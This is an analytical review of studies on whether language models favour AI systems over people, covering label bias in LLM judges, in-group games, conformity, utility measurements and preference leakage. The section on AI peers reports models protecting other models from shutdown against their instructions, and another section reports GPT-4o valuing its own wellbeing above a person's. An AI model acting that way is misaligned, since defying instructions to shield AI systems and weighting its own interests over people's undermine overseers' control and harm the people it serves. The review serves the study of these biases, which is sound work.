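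Claude's zero also averages over large differences between documents. Compared with the name Sergey, AI names lowered Claude's score for a chess essay by about a quarter of a point and raised its score for an exam answer by about as much. The effect also depended on how the document was submitted. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, adding Claude's name raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov uploaded the same answer as a file, adding the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an informal check on one document, but it suggests that a label effect measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

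Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found even smaller differences between human and AI labels. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100% under ten attributions. Compared with no attribution, crediting a statement to "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more with statements attributed to any author, human or AI.

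Spitale says in *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary for the public, that this "suggests a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". A drop of less than one point in a hundred is weak evidence of that, especially as the three models that gave lower scores to text attributed to "an LLM" also gave slightly smaller reductions to text attributed to "a person".

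Nationality had a much larger effect. Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should be expected to take the Chinese government's view. It was judging whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than whether it was sound. Germani and Spitale call such biases procedural and contrast them with human biases rooted in group identity. An AI label could work the same way if a judge expects flat prose from an AI and marks the text against that expectation.

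These small differences in score don't contradict the large differences in choice that Haverals and Martin found. Suppose a judge's scores for two equally good texts each vary between readings, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the human label adds 0.12 points, the text with that label will get the higher score about two times in three. Swapping the labels then changes each text's chance of winning by about 33 percentage points. A bias that is trivial in a single score can therefore decide a comparison between similar texts, though it would rarely matter when one text is clearly better.

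On some tasks, the label hardly affects models' ratings even though it affects people's. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a slippery slope. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 out of 5 among people who saw no label, 2.53 among those who saw an AI label and 3.35 among those who saw a human label. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels, and the models still rated the fallacious comments lower than the sound ones.

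In Nahar and colleagues' study, labels swayed the people rather than the models, the reverse of what Haverals and Martin found. A judge that can follow a comment's logic can assess it from the text alone, whereas literary style leaves more room for the author's identity to influence the verdict. The designs also differed. Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side, while Nahar and colleagues showed their judges one label at a time.

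### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

When a label names a particular AI model, the judge may also be responding to that model's reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compare their own and one another's writing with true labels, false labels and no labels. The name Gemini lowered scores wherever it appeared. Preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% under their true label to 18.5% under Gemini's name. Every name in that experiment belonged to an AI system, so neither loyalty to AI nor prejudice against it can explain the difference. Reputation could also partly explain why some models reversed their preferences between summaries when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the author names.

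Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided model names and also removed the judges' own prose. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked the 20 it found most useful, and did this 30 times. The models had distinct tastes. About half the time, a simple program could tell which model had made a selection, compared with one time in ten by guessing. But all the sentences came from the same pool, so no judge could favour its own phrasing.

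In Chae and colleagues' first experiment, the ten models scored all 300 unlabelled selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for each judge's severity and each model's skill at selecting, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. After these changes, models scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

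Self-preference therefore disappeared on average, but not necessarily in every judge. When Chae and colleagues brought back the two excluded judges and let the premium vary by judge, the average premium still wasn't significant, but the individual premiums had a standard deviation of about half a point. This resembles Yang and colleagues' result, in which judges that favoured themselves nearly cancelled out those that marked themselves down.

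In the second experiment, each judge rated selections that it had scored almost equally in the first. The instructions now described each one as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The average scores were:

| True source | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

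The label moved the score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another language model's. Compared with scores given without labels, six judges raised the score for the "own" label and lowered it for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it for their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered it for the other model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered it for both, but more for the other model's.

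Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that the models had written and a separate model had edited to make the style uniform. On a ten-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A bias toward its own work would not obviously explain why the judge rated the proposal as less feasible. The scores may partly reflect how people describe their own ideas, as exciting but hard to carry out.

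Eight of the ten judges gave a selection a lower score when it was labelled "another language model" than when it had no label. This is the important result for the scope test, because a judge loyal to AI systems in general would count another language model as being on its own side. If these judges favour anyone, they favour themselves and not AI systems as a class.

The experiment had no human label, though, so we don't know whether "a person's selection" would have scored lower still. The studies by Sun, Haverals and Popov make that unlikely, since text labeled as human was usually rated above text labeled as AI, but they used other tasks and mostly other models. An experiment with all three labels ("you", "another AI system" and "a person") on the same text would show whether a judge rates other AI systems above, below or level with people.

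Telling a model that it wrote a text doesn't always make it favor the text either. Germani and Spitale found that three of their four models agreed less with a statement when told that they had written it. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when no author was named and at 0% when told that the statement was its own, because the statement contradicted the One-China policy. Agreeing with a political claim differs from rating a piece of work, and a model may apply stricter rules to what it appears to have said in its own name.

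In Popov's second study, something in the writing affected three judges' scores more than the name attached to it. Without labels, and after adjusting for the quality of the writing and the strictness of the judge, GPT scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher and Gemini scored its own 0.55 higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. Labeling those texts with the judge's own family name instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, and had no clear effect for Claude.

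Chae and colleagues argue that if judges favoured what is familiar, they should have favoured their own selections even without labels. But a judge's characteristic selection of ready-made sentences is much less familiar to it than predictable wording. Their blind result rules out a strong preference for one's own choices, but judges may still prefer text worded as they would have worded it.

### Trust in experts and algorithms

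Labels can also describe an adviser instead of an author. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in 2024 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. All eight trusted the experts more on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered the models' trust in it further.

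The same models behaved differently when they had to bet. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on whichever would predict better next time. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the better one as often as the algorithm. The models still bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. The bias disappeared when both predictors were called algorithms, so it came from the labels.

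This is the clearest case here of models favouring a machine even though it was the worse predictor, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. A program that forecasts exam results has little in common with a chatbot beyond being software, and the models trusted the option most like themselves, the "LLM agent", less than the plain algorithm. A model that couldn't read the track records well would make the same bets if it assumed that algorithms forecast better than people. Larger models picked the better predictor more often and showed less bias.

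In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. The bets mostly followed the track records, with only a borderline tilt toward algorithms. Phelps's formula predicts this, because a judge that can read the evidence relies less on the label. When asked directly, however, the newer models were close to neutral on average, and they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older models had. A preference for humans in one generation of models may therefore not carry over to the next.

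### Borrowed prejudice and expected answers

Models may mark down AI-labelled writing because people do. Their training text contains many complaints about AI prose, and Haverals and Martin suggest that the label "AI-generated" calls up the critical language that usually surrounds it. The partial match between people and models in their study and in Sun and colleagues' supports this explanation. But the models' bias was two and a half times as large as the people's in the literary test, and in the test of logic the people had a bias that the models lacked.

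Even if the judges picked up their prejudice against AI writing from what people write about AI, it would still count against loyalty to AI systems. A judge strongly attached to AI would have to resist that prejudice, and these judges showed little sign of doing so. But the prejudice could fade or reverse as that writing changes, so it offers little lasting protection against a later bias toward AI.

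Another possible explanation is that models give answers likely to please the user. Training on human ratings can teach a model to echo people's attitudes, and a question that mentions both humans and AI encourages an AI system to answer modestly. If so, labelled tests measure politeness. Someone who suspects real loyalty to AI could go further and argue that models favour AI-written text when authorship isn't mentioned and favour humans when it is, as a person hiding a prejudice might.

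Bo and colleagues' 2024 results look like that, because the models said they trusted humans but bet on algorithms. Their 2026 results don't, because the newer models' stated preferences moved toward algorithms while their bets became fairer. Popov's filenames are also a less conspicuous cue than a direct question about humans and AI, and the judges still favored human names on AI-written texts. But Popov's prompt contained little besides a short instruction, the filename and the document, so the name was easy to notice. A better test would place the author's name among the routine details of a long task. The researcher could also tell some judges that the user admires AI writing and others that the user dislikes it. If the preference for human labels followed the user's opinion, it would be deference to the user and little evidence of how the model regards humans or AI systems.

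## How models treat humans and AI systems as recipients and partners

A model's rating of a text is only indirect evidence of how it regards the author. Experiments in which models divide points, play games with a partner or weigh one party's wellbeing against another's give more direct evidence, because the model has no writing to judge and only the recipient's identity changes.

These experiments can reveal concern for AI systems or a preference for them over people. A model has concern for AI systems if it gives their interests any weight, and a preference for them if it gives their interests more weight than people's. Suppose a model gives a person's interests a weight of 1 and an AI system's a weight of 0.2. It would spare an AI system from harm whenever doing so left nobody worse off, and someone who saw only those cases might think it was loyal to AI systems. But if an AI system and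 a person had equally much at stake, the model would side with the person. To compare the two weights, researchers need choices in which the model can help one only by making the other worse off.

### Dividing points between groups

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, by Zongwei Wang, Bincheng Gu and colleagues, comes closest to repeating Tajfel's experiment with AI agents. The researchers created 64 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each agent divided points between two others by picking one of 13 columns in a two-row payoff matrix. In one setting, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

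The three matrices differed in how much the other group's recipient lost for each point the own-group recipient gained. The table gives the payoffs in the first and middle columns (own group / other group), followed by the average column number the agents chose. Column 13 roughly mirrors column 1, so a lower number means the agents favoured their own group more.

| Matrix | Column 1 | Column 7 | Choice, all-agent setting | Choice, other group human |
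|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12 / −21 | 0 / 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal penalty | 18 / 6 | 12 / 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 19 / −14 | −2 / −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the agents averaged between 6.5 and 7.1 in every matrix. In the all-agent setting, they clearly favoured their own group, but when the other group was human, they treated both groups equally well.

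The double-penalty matrix gives the best evidence of favouritism in the all-agent setting, because favouring one's own group reduces the combined total. Column 5, which is close to the average choice, gives the own-group recipient 4 points and takes 5 from the other, whereas column 7 leaves both at zero. The half-penalty matrix produced the largest effect but is harder to interpret. Its middle column gives the two recipients a combined loss of 4 points, while either end gives them a combined gain of 5. An agent that wanted the largest total would therefore choose one of the ends regardless of group, and the group label would only need to affect which end it chose.

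Position bias doesn't explain the result. The own-group recipient was always in the top row, but the agents didn't favor that row when both recipients came from the same group. When the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix, the agents' choices moved to the other end of the matrix.

The researchers think that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with a person. The favouritism returned in runs where the researchers had led the agents to believe that no real people were taking part. The average choice fell only to between 6.2 and 6.5 in the mildest version, but as low as 2.2 in the strongest. The researchers describe these agents as uncertain whether the other group was really human, but what the agents had been led to believe goes well beyond uncertainty, so doubt alone might have a smaller effect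 or none.

These agents treated the other group fairly when they believed it was human and unfairly when they believed it was simulated. That would be bad for a person whom an agent mistakes for a program, but it isn't evidence of bias against humans as such.

The experiment also provides little evidence about loyalty to AI systems, because the agents were playing pupils at a boarding school. The researchers gave each agent a pupil's profile, and the task referred to the other agents as students. One agent explained that it chose column 1 because it rewarded "my classmate in Group A". The all-agent result therefore shows a language model acting as a schoolchild who favours classmates, much as Tajfel's schoolboys did in accounts that were probably in the model's training data. The prompt also stated that each agent's own outcome depended on what others gave it, so each had some reason to favour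 its own group in case its members reciprocated.

### Favouritism when giving has a cost

The agents in that experiment had nothing to lose, since the prompt said their own choices would earn them no points. Yujiao Chen tested how much this matters in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). Chen put agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them split ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In a second version, the agents could also keep points for themselves. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

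Twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favoured their own group when they could not keep points for themselves. The typical gap between the two recipients was about 6 points, but it fell to about 2 when the models could keep points. For GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 6.2 to 1.8. Part of that drop occurred because the model kept about 4 points, leaving only 6 to divide, but dividing those 6 in the same proportions as before would still have left a gap of 3.7.

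The wording of the free version also contributed. Removing the statement that the agent would "receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, even though the agent still had nothing to gain. The prompt for the 64 agents contained a similar statement. GPT-4o mini, the model behind those agents, still favoured its own group in Chen's costly version, by 1.5 points compared with 2.7 in the free one.

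The newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no favouritism when giving was free and less than half a point of it when giving had a cost. A result from GPT-4o mini is therefore a poor guide to how current models respond to a group label alone.

Experience affected most of the other models more than labels did. Chen had the agents play ten rounds together before testing them, and each agent kept a record of who had given what to whom. With giving still costly, this history raised favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers who had their group's label.

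To find out why, Chen replaced the real histories with invented ones. Favouritism almost disappeared when the invented history showed an agent's group treating everyone equally, and it reversed when the history showed the group favouring the other side. This happened in all fifteen OpenAI models. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had split points evenly after the real histories, responded strongly to an invented history in which each group favoured its own members. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen their group do.

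An agent with a fixed loyalty to its group should not have started favouring the other side so readily. But conformity could harm people in the same way. None of Chen's recipients were human, so we don't know whether an agent that watches other AI agents short-change people would copy them. If it did, its treatment of people would depend on how the other agents already behaved, and testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem.

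### Games against a named partner

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether a partner's identity matters in a public goods game by changing only the partner's description. Two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed returns 0.8 points to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A player therefore loses 0.2 points for each point contributed, but if both players contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

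In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3, for 20 rounds a game. Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with the same name as itself. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told its partner shared its name, in games where both players had the same instructions.

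| Instructions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good first | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Rules only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Put your own payoff first | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

These models contributed more to a partner with their own name when told to be selfish, less when told to serve the common good, and about the same when told only the rules. A model loyal to its own kind should contribute more to such a partner regardless of its instructions.

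Self-interest may explain the increase under selfish instructions. If a player expects an exact copy of itself to make the same choice, then realistically either both will contribute or neither will, and the player does better if both do. Long and Teplica suggest a similar explanation, noting that the models occasionally mentioned that their partner had reasoning abilities like their own. This doesn't explain why models instructed to serve the common good gave less. The researchers suggest that those models may have been wary of being exploited.

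The pattern also depended on the experimental setup. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who their partner was and no longer had them explain their reasoning. They describe the differences as slightly less pronounced, but their own averages show a large drop. Each of the twelve figures in the table either fell below 0.7 points or stayed below it, and several changed sign. In a third study, each model played three real copies of itself. When told to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more to partners with its own name, whereas in the first study it had given them slightly less.

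These games show that a change of wording can easily alter the apparent effect of identity. None of them included a partner described as human, so they can't establish whether a model would rather cooperate with an AI system than with a person.

### Expecting more from an AI partner

A model may also treat partners differently because it expects them to play differently. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) measured such expectations with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, which average 50, should pick 33, and one who expects the others to work that out should pick 22. If everyone keeps repeating this reasoning, they all end up at 0.

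Kim had 28 models play a guessing game against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". Twenty-one of them guessed lower against AI models than against humans. These models' typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that they rank themselves as the most rational, then other AI systems, then people. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI systems is weak, because their average guesses against the two kinds of AI differed by only about one point.

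The gap between models' guesses against AI systems and against humans is large, but it may reflect accurate prediction. People playing this game typically guess between 22 and 33, and two-thirds of that is 15 to 22, so 20 is a sensible guess against them. A model that guesses 20 is predicting people's play correctly, which is not evidence of whether it favors them.

Such expectations can even work against AI partners. In a public goods game, a model that thinks its partner reasons well might expect the partner to notice that it earns more by not contributing. The model would then contribute less to an AI partner than to a human, even if it cared about both equally. In games where the partner also acts, a model's choice therefore reflects both its regard for the partner and its forecast of what the partner will do. A division of points is easier to interpret because the recipient makes no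 move.

The same problem affects trust games, in which one player sends money that is then tripled, and the other decides how much to return. Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* that models had a relative preference for humans over other agents. This is the opposite of favouring AI systems, although the models may have expected humans to return more. The models tested are also at least two generations behind current ones.

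### Following the majority

Partners can influence a model's answers as well as its generosity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the responses of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers varied how they described the participants and measured how often a model switched from the answer it gave when alone to the wrong one. With no description, models switched 13.3% of the time.

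| How the participants were grouped | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed a wrong majority more often when it was labelled as AI assistants, a statistically significant increase over the unlabelled majority. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of models favouring AI systems over humans because of a label. The instructions may have encouraged this by referring to "AI assistants like you".

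Still, the models distinguished less between AI systems and humans than between two arbitrary colour groups. They became much more sceptical of a majority from the other colour group or from another model family, but they trusted a human majority about as much as an unlabelled one. If the models were especially sensitive to the difference between AI systems and humans, it should have produced the largest gap in the table.

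Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why humans did not receive the usual penalty for outsiders. Training may have taught the models to defer to people, or the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human by default. The first explanation resembles the norm proposed for the 64 agents. Under the second, the human label added no information, and the AI label raised the models' trust above their default level for people.

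The extra trust in AI assistants could also be an inference that AI systems do better than people on science questions and logic puzzles. That inference might be reasonable, and it would make the AI label evidence of the kind Phelps described. But the colour labels can't be evidence of ability, and they changed the models' answers too, so at least some of the effect in this experiment was a response to group membership itself.

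When the models reasoned step by step, they followed an unlabelled wrong majority only 6.7% of the time, and the AI label no longer had a significant effect. As in Phelps's formula, the label has less influence on a model that can work out the answer, so it is most likely to matter when an agent answers quickly or faces a question it can't solve.

### Putting a price on wellbeing

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure directly how much models value different parties' wellbeing. They repeatedly asked a model to choose between two outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders and treated an answer that changed with the order as a sign of indifference. They then looked for a set of values that would explain all the choices.

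Their method assumes that a model's value for an outcome varies a little from one choice to the next. If we scale the values so that this variation is 1, then

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ(value of X − value of Y),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal values give a 50% chance, a difference of 0.25 gives 60%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. For things that come in quantities, such as years of healthy life, they fitted a curve of the form

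value of *N* units = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

with separate numbers *a* and *b* for each kind of recipient. The exchange rate between two recipients is the pair of quantities that have the same value.

By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people. The first result shows self-preference, not group favouritism. The second concerns AI systems in general, but it is weaker than it sounds because a model that ranks an AI system above some particular people may still rank it below most people.

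The best argument for the method is that random answers would not fit a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that a larger model's choices were more consistent with one another, which suggests that the values describe something stable in how larger models answer.

The exchange rates themselves are much less reliable, because small preferences can produce large ratios. Suppose that a model chooses a healthy year for an AI system over one for a person 60% of the time, a difference in value of 0.25, and that *a* is the same for both recipients. One AI year is then worth *e*^(0.25/*a*) human years, which is 1.3 if *a* is 1 and about 12 if *a* is 0.1. The model's preference between the two recipients is the same in both cases, but in the second its choices depend so little on quantity that it would choose ten healthy years over one for the same person only 59% of the time. Few people would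 conclude from such choices that the model values one AI year as much as twelve human years.

Another problem with forcing a choice between two answers is that the model can't treat the outcomes equally. Chen found that the newest models divide points equally when the task allows it. Asking each question in both orders cancels position bias, but the wording of the outcomes can still tilt the answers slightly, and the exchange-rate formula can magnify that tilt. Letting the model call the outcomes equally good would show whether it actually prefers one.

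The choices also had no consequences, and in Chen's experiment free choices produced much more favouritism than costly ones. It isn't clear what the models took AI wellbeing to mean. A year of healthy life is a familiar measure for people, but there is no agreed equivalent for a language model. GPT-4o may have been drawing on stories about sentient machines, in which case its choices would be weak evidence of how it would allocate a hospital's budget or a company's computing power.

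These results may not carry over to later models. In Chen's free version of the points task, GPT-4o gave its own group 3.8 points more than the other, while GPT-6 Astra gave both groups the same. That task involved arbitrary groups and no humans, so it measured something different, but the result shows how much a tendency found in GPT-4o can change within two years.

### AI peers and human colleagues

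Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown, even against their instructions. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers thought the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Only the second would be loyalty to AI systems as a group. Comparing this behavior with how models treat humans in the same position can help distinguish the two explanations.

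A replication later in 2026 made this comparison with four models, each assessing the work of a colleague with whom it had a record of good, mixed or poor cooperation. The colleague was either an AI agent facing shutdown or a human employee facing dismissal, and everything else stayed the same. The models protected AI agents and humans to a similar extent, with no significant difference. Another model that read their reports could nearly always tell whether the colleague was a person or an AI system, so the models had not overlooked this.

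This result favours the first explanation. If solidarity among AI systems were the main cause, replacing the AI agent with a person should have greatly reduced the protection. Potter and colleagues also found that models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, which looks more like loyalty to a good colleague than to AI systems as a group. Chen's agents behaved similarly when an individual's record conflicted with their group label. Given a stingy member of their own group and a generous member of the other, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group.

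The comparison can't rule out a modest preference for AI systems, because with 50 to 100 runs in each condition, a single test could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The stakes also differed, since a dismissed employee can look for another job, while a model that is shut down may never run again. A model that gave equal weight to the interests of both might therefore be expected to protect the AI agent more, but one that treated the existence of AI interests as doubtful should have protected the human more.

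The models also never had to choose between the two colleagues. They protected both equally in separate cases, which shows that they give some weight to each. But even the imaginary model with a weight of 1 for people and 0.2 for AI systems might protect each colleague when the other has nothing to lose. A preference would show more clearly in a case where the employee would lose the job if the agent kept running.

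## Where favour toward AI would come from, and whether it can be removed

Favour toward AI could have at least three origins. Models may learn group loyalty from human text and apply it to themselves. They may acquire a shared taste because developers train them on machine-written text and on other models' ratings. Or their training as assistants may give them a group, AI, to be loyal to.

These origins can combine, but each predicts something different. A model that has learned human group feeling should favour whichever group a prompt puts it in, and AI systems would be one such group. If the favour comes from a shared taste, it should depend on a text's style regardless of who wrote it, and should disappear when there is no text to judge, as when a model divides points. If the favour depends on how a model describes itself, changing that description should redirect the favour.

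### Group feeling learned from human text

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models each write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then compared the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" with the odds after "They are". For negative sentences, they compared the odds after "They are" with the odds after "We are".

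In the table, a ratio of 1 means no bias. A ratio of 1.93 means that if 30% of the "They are" sentences are positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences are.

| Who wrote the sentences | "We are" more positive | "They are" more negative |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models given only the opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| People, on the web | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models, in real chats | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in the same chats | 1.86 | 2.58 |
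| Three older model families | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same families after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |

The tweets came from US Republicans and Democrats. Hu and colleagues filtered them and retrained the smallest version of GPT-2 to find out which sentences increased the model's biases. Removing half of the positive sentences about "we", or half of the negative ones about "they", made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced both biases to roughly their level before training on the tweets, or lower, and the favour toward "we" almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the bias comes from the text, although the model had only 124 million parameters and they didn't filter its original training data.

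Ordinary assistant training also reduced these biases. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile toward "they" but no less favourable toward "we". Training on human preferences lowered both biases.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) tested five, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. All five favoured "we", and all except DeepSeek's model were hostile toward "they". *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in ten Chinese models. Its 2026 version adds that instruction training often narrowed the gap in sentiment, while the gap in toxic language was more persistent.

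But the "we" in these sentences is seldom an AI. In Hu and colleagues' examples, it is a group of talented young people or an apologetic company. A model that continues such a sentence favours the plausible speaker's group. Similarly, in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), a model playing a white person predicted more sadness for a white person than for a black person in the same situation. Models have clearly learned how people favour their own groups, and they reproduce that favouritism for groups they don't belong to. It is much less clear that they favour AI systems in this way without being prompted to.

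Soffer and colleagues argue that models have learned the habit without the motive behind it. They compare their results with a 1990 experiment in which people gave an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when an unlabelled majority did, 58% when the majority was their own group and 8% when it was another group. The models averaged 13.3%, 16.7% and 7.6% in the corresponding conditions. A habit copied from text might well be weaker than an evolved drive and easier for step-by-step reasoning to override, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to settle this.

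Assistant training may be a limited remedy, changing how a model writes about other groups more than how it treats them. It made the models in Hu and colleagues' study write less hostile sentences about outsiders, but the models in the conformity study had also had such training and still discounted most outsiders' answers.

### A taste passed on through training data

Developers often have a strong model answer thousands of questions and then train a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student learns the strong model's habits of tone and layout along with the content. If the strong model later judges the student's work, it may score that work highly because it shares those habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens.

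GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, and did the same with a Qwen model. They used versions that hadn't yet had assistant training, so that the copies wouldn't already have another model's habits. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another.

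The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the score is 20%. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, equivalent to a split of about 62% to 38%.

The score shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

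| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's own student wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Closely related model from the same company | 8.9% |
| Older model from the same company | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the judge's preference can persist through an extra generation of training. One student model learned from the judge, a second learned from the first one's answers, and the judge still favoured the second student. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of machine-written text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

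Ratings had a much smaller effect. When Li and colleagues trained student models on human-written answers first, and then used the strong models only to pick the better of two answers, the score was 5.2%. Text written by the strong models is therefore the more likely source of a shared taste, at least in this experiment, although commercial developers may use far more machine ratings.

The students of GPT-4o and Llama produced almost no leakage, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. Every large score involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may already have had similar tastes, which would explain why neither showed much preference for its own student. This would fit the shared taste in the product data, where models barely distinguished their own descriptions from other models'.

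The judges didn't seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify a student's answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, which is about chance or worse. A small classifier that the researchers trained to tell the three sets of students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain distinguishing traces. The judges' verdicts responded to something that the judges couldn't identify when asked.

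None of these comparisons included human writing, so they show how a model can come to favour related models but not why it would favour AI text over human text. If many developers train on text from a few leading models, many models will acquire similar habits that human writing lacks. The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from the retrieval systems whose preference changed with the wording of their training passages, since they had no assistant persona.

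A preference for style can't explain all favour toward AI, however. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, labelling the other participants as AI made a wrong majority more persuasive, even though their answers were single letters, which have no style to prefer.

### Telling a model what it is

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) describe discovering the effect of self-description by accident. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had it write one of two AI names after each. On the ChatGPT website, it paired good words with GPT and bad words with the rival at least 90% of the time. The preference vanished when they used the developer interface, apparently because the model received no description of itself there. The researchers then added one line to its instructions.

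| What the added line told GPT-4o | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini | Answers favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No line added | 53% | 51% |
| It was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| It was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same tendency, though telling it that it was ChatGPT only reduced its preference for Gemini to about even. The effect even appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers invented. Kingo can't have had a reputation in the training data, so the identity itself must have led to the positive word choices.

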